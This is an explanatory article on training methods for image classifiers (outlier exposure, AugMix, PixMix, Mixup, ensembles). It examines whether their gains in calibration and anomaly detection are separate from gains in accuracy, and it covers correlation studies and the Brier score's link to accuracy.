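Low confidence can mean that an image belongs to no known class, or that the network may have confused two classes it knows. Outlier exposure trains the network to have low confidence in the first case. This could make confidence less useful for finding mistakes on familiar images, and a high AUROC for anomaly detection would not reveal the problem.

Suppose a network labels 100 photos of cats and dogs and gets 90 right. Its confidence is 99% for the right answers, 70% for the wrong ones, and 80% for photos of house numbers. Confidence then separates right from wrong answers perfectly. The AUROC for detecting house numbers is 90%, because the network is less confident about them than about the 90 correctly labelled photos but more confident than about the other ten. Now suppose that training with outliers makes the network 95% confident about every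 cat and dog and 55% confident about every house number. The AUROC for house numbers rises to 100% and accuracy stays the same, but a user can no longer use confidence to find the ten wrong answers and check them by hand.

The added loss does not prevent this, because it rewards uncertainty on outliers and does not depend on how confidence varies among familiar images. Testing whether this happens in practice would require measuring how well confidence separates right from wrong answers on familiar images alone, and neither the original paper nor the PixMix paper includes that experiment.

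The calibration results are not a substitute. In the original paper, outlier exposure reduced the RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 19.4 to 9.3, with the temperature tuned in both cases. But half of the test inputs were anomalies, which counted as mistakes whatever the network answered, so lower confidence on them could account for the whole improvement. On ordinary images, the PixMix tables show that outlier exposure made calibration slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and somewhat better on CIFAR-100. Even perfect calibration would not help the user in the example, since the flat cats-and-dogs classifier is perfectly calibrated and its confidence still doesn't show which answers are wrong.

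This matters for any system that withholds doubtful answers or passes them to a person. A hospital might use outlier exposure so that its scan reader rejects photos of the wrong body part. The hospital should test the same confidence score on ordinary scans with known diagnoses before relying on it to find misread scans.

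## Experiments with AugMix and PixMix

Unlike outlier exposure, AugMix and PixMix alter the photos the network has to recognise and leave their labels unchanged. Developers have long used altered photos, such as flipped and cropped copies, to raise accuracy, so these two methods are much more likely than outlier exposure to do the same.

### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, wanted networks to stay accurate and well calibrated under kinds of corruption that were absent from training. A network that trains on one kind of corruption tends to memorise it and remain weak against others, so the training images need variety. But a long series of alterations soon makes a photo unrecognisable. AugMix instead blends several lightly altered versions:

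1. Make three versions of a photo. For each, apply a chain of one to three operations drawn at random, such as rotating the photo or reducing its number of colours.
2. Blend the three versions pixel by pixel, with random weights that sum to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original photo, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered copy.
5. Run the network on the original and on both copies, and penalise it if its three predictions differ.

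The penalty uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $p$ be the network's prediction for the original photo, $p'$ and $p''$ its predictions for the copies, and $M$ the average of all three. The loss is

$$-\log p_y+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p;p';p''),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(p;p';p'')=\tfrac13\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p'\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p''\,\|\,M]\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/M_k)$ measures how far a prediction is from the average. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the original, 90% on the first copy and 60% on the second. The average is 80% and the divergence is 0.059. It would be zero if all three predictions were the same.

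The label appears only in the first term, which depends on the original photo. From the copies, the network learns to keep its prediction steady when a photo changes but its subject stays recognisable. To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that resemble the test corruptions, including changes in contrast and brightness.

### AugMix's accuracy, robustness and calibration

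The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50, a common network with 50 layers. The comparison methods included AutoAugment, which searches for the combination of alterations that gives the best accuracy on held-out photos, and Stylized ImageNet, which adds copies of the photos repainted in other visual styles.

| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7 |
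| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9 |

AugMix is 1.5 points more accurate than standard training, so it fails the strong claim against that baseline. It is only 0.4 points more accurate than AutoAugment, and both trained for 180 passes through the data. Each pass takes more computation with AugMix, which runs the network on three images for every one that AutoAugment uses. But AutoAugment also has to search for its alterations, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that AugMix requires far less computation. The most robust network in the table, which combines AugMix with Stylized ImageNet, is less accurate than the standard one.

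The CIFAR-10 results cover four kinds of network. Each cell gives the figure for standard training and then for AugMix, in percent:

| Network | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 6.1 → 6.5 | 30.8 → 15.0 | 5.4 → 2.2 | 21.2 → 5.2 |
| DenseNet | 5.8 → 4.9 | 30.7 → 12.7 | 7.5 → 5.0 | 26.7 → 11.7 |
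| Wide ResNet | 5.2 → 4.9 | 26.9 → 11.2 | 6.8 → 4.2 | 27.6 → 8.7 |
| ResNeXt | 4.3 → 4.2 | 27.5 → 10.9 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 16.4 → 8.3 |

Only DenseNet became clearly more accurate on clean images. AllConvNet became slightly less accurate, but its calibration on clean images improved more than any other network's, and its error on corrupted images fell by half. Higher accuracy on clean images can't explain those improvements.

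Hendrycks and colleagues also removed parts of AugMix to see how much each contributes. With the Wide ResNet, applying one random chain of operations to each photo cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending several chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss cut it to 11.2%. The consistency loss made more difference on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the error from 39.8% to 35.9%. Most of the benefit still comes from varied, blended images. The ablation covers only corrupted images, so it doesn't show which part of AugMix affects clean accuracy or calibration.

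### How PixMix works

PixMix also blends altered copies of a photo, but it adds pictures from outside the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate a particular unit in a trained network. They chose both for their structural complexity. A fractal has contours, junctions and repeated patterns, whereas random noise is unpredictable but has no organisation.

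The procedure for each training photo is:

1. Start with the photo, or half the time with a copy altered by one random operation.
2. Pick a number of mixing rounds at random, from zero to four.
3. In each round, pick either a newly altered copy of the photo or a picture from the collection.
4. Combine it with the current image by addition or multiplication, with random weights.
5. Train on the result with the photo's own label and the ordinary log loss.

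If $x$ is the current image and $z$ the picture to mix in, a round replaces $x$ with one of

$$a\,x+b\,z \qquad\text{or}\qquad x^{a}\,z^{b}$$

where the second formula applies to each pixel separately. The weights $a$ and $b$ are independent and needn't sum to 1. There is no consistency loss, so each step runs the network on one image, and two rounds of mixing are enough on average.

Hendrycks and colleagues were surprised to find that this procedure improved anomaly detection. It does not reward uncertainty, and one might even expect it to harm detection, because it trains the network to label very strange pictures with confidence.

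### PixMix against different baselines

The PixMix experiments include three other popular augmentation methods. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, describe most methods that mix two photos $x_1$ and $x_2$ with one pair of formulas:

$$\tilde x=B\odot x_1+(1-B)\odot x_2,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

Here $B$ holds a weight for each pixel and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Mixup gives every pixel the same weight $\lambda$. CutMix sets the weights to 0 inside a rectangle and 1 outside it, which pastes a patch of one photo onto the other. It mixes the labels in proportion to area. Cutout blanks out a square of a single photo and keeps its label.

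The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 are below. The baseline uses only cropping and flipping, and AugMix runs without its consistency loss to save memory.

| Method | Clean error | mCE | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, corrupted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9% | 78.2 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 79.7% |
| Cutout | 22.6% | 76.9 | 3.8 | 11.1 | 81.7% |
| Mixup | 22.7% | 72.7 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 72.2% |
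| CutMix | 22.9% | 77.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 78.4% |
| AutoAugment | 22.4% | 73.8 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 84.4% |
| AugMix | 22.8% | 71.0 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 84.2% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 85.7% |

PixMix's clean error is 1.3 points lower than the baseline's, and it improves every safety measure in the table. It has the same clean error as Cutout, but its AUROC is 4.0 points higher and its mCE is 11.1 lower. AutoAugment is slightly more accurate than PixMix and equally well calibrated on clean images. PixMix's AUROC is only 1.3 points higher than AutoAugment's, a difference that another training run might not reproduce, but its mCE is lower by a large margin of 8.0.

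Compared with ordinary augmentation, PixMix improves safety but not accuracy. This seems the fairer comparison because Cutout and AutoAugment were already available, so a developer could have gained 1.3 points of accuracy without PixMix. However, a version of PixMix that mixes in only fractals reached a clean error of 22.0%, 0.4 points lower than AutoAugment's, with an AUROC of 85.3% and an mCE of 68.2. Hendrycks and colleagues' default version includes feature visualizations and is less accurate but better calibrated on corrupted images.

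#### The extra 90 epochs

Some of the 1.3-point gain over the baseline may come from longer training. Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 90 epochs, because augmentation methods can take longer to converge. They don't say whether they also trained the baseline for the extra epochs.

Two details suggest that it did not. The baseline's clean error of 23.9% matches that of the standard ResNet-50 in the AugMix paper, which was trained from scratch. Also, all six augmentation methods in the table beat the baseline by 1.0 to 1.5 points, although they work in quite different ways. One of them, Cutout, had not been shown to help at ImageNet scale, according to the AugMix paper. A shared cause such as extra training would explain this pattern well, though neither detail proves it.

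The comparison with Cutout and AutoAugment avoids the problem if those methods also trained for 90 epochs, as the description implies. The CIFAR experiments avoid it too, because every method trained for 100 epochs. PixMix lowered clean error from 4.4% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.3% to 20.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 difference is less than twice its standard error of about 0.6 points. Cutout had lower clean error than PixMix on both datasets, at 3.6% and 19.9%.

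### Safety at equal accuracy

On each CIFAR dataset, PixMix happens to tie with another method on clean error, which gives two matched comparisons:

| Dataset and method | Clean error | Mean corruption error | RMS calibration error, clean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mixup | 4.2% | 21.0 | 12.5 | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PixMix | 4.2% | 9.5 | 2.6 | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CutMix | 20.3% | 51.5 | 12.2 | 74.4% |
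| CIFAR-100, PixMix | 20.3% | 30.5 | 7.0 | 89.3% |

These gaps can't come from accuracy on ordinary images. But Mixup and CutMix are flattering opponents. Mixup doubles the baseline's calibration error on CIFAR-10, and CutMix lowers its AUROC on CIFAR-100. Comparing different versions of PixMix is more informative, because the rest of the method stays the same. Hendrycks and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100:

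| What the method mixes in | Clean error | Mean corruption error | RMS calibration error, corrupted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 21.3% | 50.0 | 31.2 | 77.7% |
| Altered copies, fractals and feature visualizations (default) | 20.3% | 30.5 | 8.1 | 89.3% |
| Altered copies and random natural photographs | 19.6% | 34.5 | 12.9 | 86.2% |
| Altered copies only | 19.9% | 34.1 | 15.5 | 86.5% |
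| Fractals and feature visualizations, without altered copies | 20.6% | 31.1 | 6.0 | 89.7% |
| Altered copies and feature visualizations | 21.5% | 30.3 | 9.9 | 88.1% |
| Altered copies and black-and-white fractals | 20.3% | 33.9 | 12.0 | 82.5% |

The version with natural photographs is the most accurate but not the safest. Its clean error is 0.7 points lower than the default's, but its AUROC is 3.1 points worse, and it is less robust and less well calibrated on corrupted images. The accuracy gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because the default's clean error ranged from 19.7% to 20.3% when Hendrycks and colleagues changed only the number of rounds and the mixing strength.

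The version with feature visualizations alone is stronger evidence. Its clean error is 0.2 points higher than that of ordinary training, but it raises AUROC by 10.4 points and removes about two fifths of the error on corrupted images. It satisfies the strong claim on CIFAR-100. The default and the version with black-and-white fractals have the same clean error but differ by 6.8 points in AUROC. Across all eleven versions of PixMix in the two ablations, the correlation between clean error and AUROC is about −0.1, so accuracy barely predicts detection performance within this narrow range.

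Developers can also raise accuracy by combining PixMix with another method. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined it with CutMix on CIFAR-100, clean error fell from 20.3% to 19.9% and AUROC barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.5%.

### Where PixMix's safety gains are largest

PixMix helps most with artificial patterns. On ImageNet, it cut the error under Gaussian noise from 78% to 53% of AlexNet's error, but the error under motion blur only from 81% to 77%. In its own paper, AugMix cut the motion blur error much more, from 84% to 66%.

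The same pattern appears in anomaly detection by a network that classifies scenes from Places365. PixMix raised the network's average AUROC from 64.2% to 87.6%, close to the result for outlier exposure. About 84% of that increase came from three of the seven kinds of anomaly (two kinds of random noise and computer-generated blobs), which the network detected perfectly with PixMix. On photos of unfamiliar kinds of scene, AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%.

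Hospitals and carmakers are more likely to encounter unfamiliar objects in ordinary photos than images of random noise. PixMix's average AUROC therefore overstates how much the method would help them, though noise from a broken camera is also a hazard.

### Mixup raises accuracy and harms detection

Better classification alone does not explain better anomaly detection, because some methods improve accuracy but make detection worse. On ImageNet, Mixup lowered clean error from 23.9% to 22.7% but lowered AUROC from 79.7% to 72.2%. It also lowered AUROC on both CIFAR datasets, where its effect on accuracy was within sampling error. On CIFAR-100, Cutout lowered clean error by 1.4 points and AUROC by 3.4 points compared with the baseline.

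This is probably because Mixup makes networks underconfident on ordinary photos, so low confidence is a poorer sign that a photo is unfamiliar. But on ImageNet, a second detection measure, which depends more on whether the highest anomaly scores go to real anomalies, rose slightly, from 48.6% to 51.3%. Mixup also improved robustness, lowering mCE from 78.2 to 72.7.

A developer who used Mixup to improve "safety" in general would therefore get higher accuracy and robustness but, by the usual measure, worse anomaly detection. Whether Mixup satisfies even the weak claim depends on the safety measure.

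### Combining augmentation with ensembles

Deep ensembles and augmentation each raise accuracy and can improve calibration, so it seems natural to use both. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that the combination can be less well calibrated than an ensemble alone. They tested deep ensembles of four networks and a cheaper method called BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights. These are the results on CIFAR-100, with expected calibration error in percentage points:

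| Ensemble and training | Accuracy | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 81.85% | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| BatchEnsemble with Mixup | 83.12% | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| BatchEnsemble with CAMixup | 83.02% | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix | 83.57% | 2.96 | 7.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.7% | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Deep ensemble with Mixup | 83.90% | 9.42 | 8.9 |
| Deep ensemble with CAMixup | 83.68% | 5.22 | 8.6 |
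| Deep ensemble with AugMix | 84.15% | 5.13 | 6.7 |

Mixup raised the accuracy of both ensembles by more than a point but more than tripled their calibration error on clean images, because the underconfidence from its blended labels adds to the underconfidence from averaging. Wen and colleagues found the same effect in ensembles with strong label smoothing, which moves some probability from the right class to all the others. On corrupted images, where networks are usually overconfident, the lower confidence helps.

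Their remedy, CAMixup, applies Mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, the method compares the network's accuracy and average confidence for each class on held-out images. It then applies Mixup in the next pass to the classes whose average confidence is at least as high as their accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with BatchEnsemble, CAMixup applied Mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, and to cars and ships, which are easier to classify, in less than 10%.

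For BatchEnsemble, CAMixup kept nearly all the extra accuracy and brought the calibration error below that of the plain ensemble. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that for deep ensembles it only partly reversed the loss of calibration. One can also fit a temperature to the finished ensemble, as Rahaman and Thiery recommend. In Wen and colleagues' tests, adding temperature scaling to CAMixup improved calibration further on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

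Wen and colleagues argue that AugMix should combine with ensembles without trouble, because it doesn't change the labels. Their results support this for BatchEnsemble, and for deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, where calibration error fell from 0.78 to 0.59 points. But on CIFAR-100 AugMix raised a deep ensemble's calibration error from 2.1 to 5.13 points, so blended labels can't fully explain why combining augmentation with ensembles can hurt calibration. Wu and Gales's argument about ensembles of calibrated networks is more general, since it applies whatever labels the networks trained on.

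*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each member of the ensemble with a different kind of augmentation. It also leaves some training images unaltered, to avoid harming calibration on ordinary photos. The paper reports that this method avoids the harm Wen and colleagues found and improves calibration on both ordinary and shifted images, but it also raises accuracy on both.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

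Recent work on Mixup shows again that calibration can improve while accuracy barely changes. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds a training objective that prepares a network for the worst case among data distributions close to the training data. Adding this objective to NoisyMix, a relative of Mixup that also adds noise, cut the expected calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 20.76% to 7.77%, while accuracy rose by only 0.25 points. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the error fell from 21.88% to 12.95% and accuracy dropped by 0.14 points. Calibration improved in all six comparisons, and accuracy on corrupted images never changed by more than 1.5 points.

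The choice of baseline matters even more for vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In *MergeMix* (2025), the small transformer DeiT-Small reached 75.46% accuracy on ImageNet without mixing, 78.74% with Mixup and 80.16% with CutMix. Almost any reasonable augmentation method would look like a large advance in capability when compared with a transformer trained without mixing. Mixup's lead over no mixing disappeared when 80% of each image was covered (51.45% against 51.65%), but CutMix still led by 4.3 points.

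Augmentation methods differ little in accuracy. In the fine-tuning tests in *InstructMixup* (2026), the accuracies of networks trained with Mixup, AugMix and PixMix were within about 0.4 points of one another. This fits the ImageNet comparison, in which PixMix was no more accurate than the ordinary augmentation methods.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc anomaly detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, including versions trained with AugMix, PixMix, Mixup and CutMix. The architecture and dataset were the same, so the networks differed mainly in how they were trained. Average AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about that of the ordinary network (76.19%), then fell slightly as better training recipes pushed accuracy higher.

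They attribute the decline partly to strong regularization such as Mixup and CutMix, which compresses the network's internal features and narrows the range of its top logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detectors that rely on the network's output or on particular activation patterns degrade most, while those that measure distances or broader statistics of the features are more stable. The pairing of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. An augmentation method that looks harmful with one detector may look harmless with another, so an AUROC from a single detector is weak evidence about the training method.

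## Comparisons across many models: does accuracy alone predict good uncertainty?

The weak claim is about how a method's safety gain compares with the gain ordinary models make by becoming more accurate. To estimate the ordinary gain, researchers measure accuracy and a safety metric on dozens or hundreds of trained models and correlate the two. If the correlation is strong, building a more accurate model is enough to improve the safety metric, so a better score alone is weak evidence of progress on safety.

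Most of these studies use the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw scores. For $n$ models without ties it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s rank by accuracy and its rank by safety. Suppose five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by accuracy and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by calibration. The squared gaps add up to 4, so the correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. Researchers usually flip the sign of error measures first, so that a positive correlation means that more accurate models tend to be safer.

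### Detecting unknown classes

Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the ImageNet accuracy of a set of models against how well the models detect anomalies. Detection improves with accuracy among models with ordinary training, but Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that detection can also improve "without substantial capabilities externalities".

The plot supports that conclusion, but the trend also means that capability research improves anomaly detection without any work on detection itself. A ranking of detectors will therefore favour those built on accurate classifiers, unless every detector uses the same classifier.

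Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether a good classifier is all one needs to detect unknown classes. They trained a small network on some of a dataset's classes and kept the others for the test, for example six known and four unknown classes of CIFAR-10. Across three training methods and the usual small datasets, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. (This is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

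The 0.95 correlation probably exaggerates the link, because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and unknown digits are easy to spot. Both tasks are much harder with the small photos of Tiny ImageNet. Pooling digits and photos would produce a high correlation even if, within each dataset, more accurate models were no better at spotting unknown classes.

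The ImageNet experiments by Vaze and colleagues avoid this problem. They took ready-made classifiers of several designs, all trained on the same 1,000 classes, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes from the larger ImageNet collection. The "hard" classes are close to the known ones in ImageNet's tree of concepts, and the "easy" classes are far away. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining data had included some of the "unknown" classes.

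In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) repeated the comparison with 525 classifiers. For each classifier, they sorted thousands of unknown classes by how confidently it mislabelled them, and built eleven tests of increasing difficulty. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65.

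Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some drop is expected, because these classifiers differ less in accuracy. But the correlation between detection and how well a classifier identifies its own mistakes on familiar images rose, from between 0.4 and 0.5 for all the classifiers to between 0.54 and 0.77 for this group. So accuracy is no longer the best guide to detection among these classifiers. Similarly, Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC stopped rising with accuracy among the better versions of ResNet-50.

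#### Raising accuracy to improve detection

Vaze and colleagues also tested whether raising accuracy causes better detection. To raise accuracy, they trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with stronger augmentation and label smoothing. Its AUROC was 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 82.7% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the 67.7% and 57.7% that other researchers had reported for the same kind of detector. Differences in set-up between the two teams may account for part of the gain.

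They then gave one of the best specialised detectors the same improved training. After they also changed how the ordinary classifier scores anomalies, the two had average AUROCs within 0.03 points of each other. They suspect that much of the reported progress in this field came from higher accuracy, which papers on new detectors often don't report. If they are right, some researchers built what Hendrycks and Mazeika call model C and reported only its safety score.

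Detection can also improve while accuracy stays fixed. Scoring inputs by the network's highest logit instead of its highest probability raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 93.6%. This post-hoc change doesn't alter any of the classifier's answers.

When Galil and colleagues made the same change on ImageNet, it worsened detection for most of the classifiers but improved it by 10.6% for a large vision transformer, which was already the best detector in their collection. ODIN, another post-hoc score, helped most models but harmed others. So although accuracy predicts detection fairly well across ImageNet classifiers, changing only the score can still make detection much better or worse.

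### Calibration and the Brier score

Ren and colleagues applied the same design to many safety benchmarks, including tests of bias, ethics, truthfulness and security. They covered calibration but left out anomaly detection because they thought it lacked well-established benchmarks.

For language models they first needed a measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. These went into a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test, rescaled so that every column had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighting of the tests that spreads the models out the most:

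$$w^*=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\mathrm{Var}(Bw),\qquad \text{capabilities score}_i=(Bw^*)_i$$

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. For image classifiers, the paper used ImageNet accuracy instead.

Ren and colleagues then computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. They call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, two capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. For calibration, they replaced the capabilities score with accuracy on the same test. The language test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

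| Models | Correlation of accuracy with RMS calibration error | Correlation of accuracy with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| Base models, MMLU | 2.5% | 98.6% |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 15.2% | 98.5% |

(Base models are language models before the extra training that turns them into chat assistants.) Calibration has little to do with capability when measured by RMS calibration error, but it is almost the same thing as accuracy when measured by the Brier score. The correlations changed little when Ren and colleagues used other language tests or tuned the temperature.

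The refinement part of the Brier score shrinks as accuracy rises, and differences in accuracy between models affect the score much more than differences in calibration. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a lower Brier score and advertise better calibration, even if the model's confidence were no more trustworthy than before. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", which means presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

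Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. This is true of temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged, but not of deep ensembles or AugMix, which can change it. They recommend RMS calibration error for comparisons both on a single model and across many models, which is the safer choice.

Their low correlations are less certain than their high ones. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 20% could reflect a true value anywhere from about −20% to 55%, which includes values above their threshold of 40%. That range assumes the models are independent, but eight of the 26 belong to the Qwen 1.5 series. The number of image classifiers is unclear, since the text mentions 44 and the appendix lists 27. The language models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

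#### Opposite trends in different families

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a larger study, supports the low correlation. It measured the expected calibration error of 523 ImageNet classifiers and found almost no correlation with accuracy. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that calibration tends to get worse as networks grow, but they compared far fewer networks.

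The overall figure does not show the strong trends within families of networks that share a design. The table gives the correlation of accuracy with calibration and with the AUROC for spotting mistakes, which is the probability that a network is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Family | Models | Accuracy and calibration | Accuracy and spotting mistakes |
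|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| ViT | 31 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| XCiT | 28 | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
| DLA | 10 | −0.90 | 0.64 |

More accurate XCiT networks are better calibrated, while more accurate RegNetY networks are worse calibrated. When Galil and colleagues pooled all the families, these trends largely cancelled out. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't mean that accuracy and calibration are unrelated in every kind of network. (Some of their families are too small to interpret. With four models, a perfect correlation in one direction or the other has a one-in-twelve chance of arising by luck.)

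This matters for the weak claim because the improvement expected from higher accuracy alone depends on the network family. Suppose a new training method makes an XCiT network more accurate and better calibrated. Calibration also improves with accuracy across other XCiT networks, so the method may have added nothing beyond the accuracy gain. The same improvements in a RegNetY network would be impressive because they would go against that family's trend.

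These results also weaken Vaze and colleagues' explanation of their own findings. They note that a network trained on unlimited data with a suitable loss would be perfectly calibrated, and infer that more accurate networks should be better calibrated and so less confident about unknown classes. But more accurate networks are not generally better calibrated, and good calibration on familiar classes doesn't guarantee low confidence on unknown ones, so the link between accuracy and detection needs another explanation.

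### Spotting a classifier's own mistakes

Across 523 classifiers, accuracy had a correlation of just 0.03 with the AUROC for detecting mistakes. For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer, when both must label every image. But suppose a hospital wants at least 95% accuracy and lets the network decline doubtful cases. The transformer can exceed 95% while labeling nearly half of the images, but EfficientNet-V2-XL can't guarantee 95% however many it declines, because it makes too many of its mistakes with high confidence.

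Ding and colleagues (2019) objected that this AUROC can rise when a model becomes less accurate. Suppose a classifier labels four photos with confidences of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, and only the 60% answer is wrong. The wrong answer ranks below two of the three right ones, so the AUROC is 67%. If the classifier also gets the 50% answer wrong, both wrong answers rank below both right ones, so the AUROC rises to 100% even though accuracy falls from 75% to 50%.

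Galil and colleagues reply that a real network's confidence would probably change along with its answer. They add that the altered classifier is more useful in one way, because its user knows exactly which answers to trust. They also found no general tendency for less accurate models to have higher AUROC, and the classifier with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate of the 523. The reply is convincing for real networks, but the example still shows why researchers should report accuracy next to this AUROC, since someone who needs labels for all four photos is worse off with the altered classifier.

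### Correlated metrics and the effects of methods

A correlation across models describes a metric and doesn't measure the effect of any particular method. Suppose four networks have accuracies of 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% and calibration errors of 6, 4, 4 and 6 points. The correlation is zero. A new training method then adds two points of accuracy to every network and removes three points of calibration error. The correlation is still zero, but the method has raised capability and fails the strong claim. AugMix similarly lowered both the clean error and the calibration error of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

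Ren and colleagues' conclusion that calibration is fairly separate from capability therefore applies to calibration error as a metric. It doesn't show that calibration research has no effect on capability. In their own data, RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, but the correlation with accuracy missed this difference because it was nearly the same for both groups.

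The reverse mistake is to dismiss a method because its safety metric correlates with accuracy. Outlier exposure and switching to the highest logit both raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 without raising accuracy.

A correlation is also not enough to test the weak claim, which depends on how much safety usually improves with each point of accuracy. The Spearman correlation can be 1 even if AUROC rises by only a tenth of a point when accuracy rises by ten points. Testing a method requires the slope of the trend, or at least an upper bound on it.

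On ImageNet, PixMix added 1.3 points of accuracy and 6.0 points of AUROC. Accuracy could explain the whole AUROC gain only if each point of accuracy raised AUROC by about 4.6 points. A linear trend that steep can't hold across ImageNet classifiers, because it would raise AUROC by 69 points between 70% and 85% accuracy, and only 50 points separate chance from perfect detection. PixMix therefore very probably satisfies the weak claim on the anomalies in that test.

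#### Comparing the same network with and without a method

Alongside their survey, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differ in a single respect, which gives more direct evidence about methods. Temperature scaling usually improved both calibration and the ability to spot mistakes, and by construction it can't change accuracy. But the ability to spot mistakes tended to get worse in networks that needed a temperature above 1. Calibration error also rose in some cases, because the procedure chooses the temperature that minimises log loss, which doesn't always minimise calibration error.

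Knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the predicted probabilities of a "teacher", helped most of the training methods compared. It almost always improved the student's ability to spot mistakes, even when the teacher was much worse at this than the student became. The models compared with and without distillation share an architecture and the rest of their training, but their accuracy may differ. These results can therefore support the weak claim, but the strong claim would also require comparing accuracy.

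*What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduces a test-bed for controlled comparisons at ImageNet scale. It trains, calibrates and evaluates eight algorithms in one automated pipeline, so differences in training set-up are less likely to decide the result. The two best options for measuring uncertainty about both familiar and unfamiliar classes were ensembles of ordinary classifiers and MIMO, which trains one network to make several predictions at once. Even with a shared pipeline, an ensemble's lead could come from its higher accuracy.

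Researchers in anomaly detection often hold the classifier fixed when they compare detectors, so differences in accuracy can't decide the result. Ren and colleagues doubt that such practices last once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better classifier is an easy way to raise the score. They point to corruption robustness, where early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for ordinary accuracy, but later work drifted towards metrics that did not. They would rather build the control into the metric. RMS calibration error does this by leaving out the refinement part of the Brier score.

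## Language models: ensembles, confidence signals and calibration training

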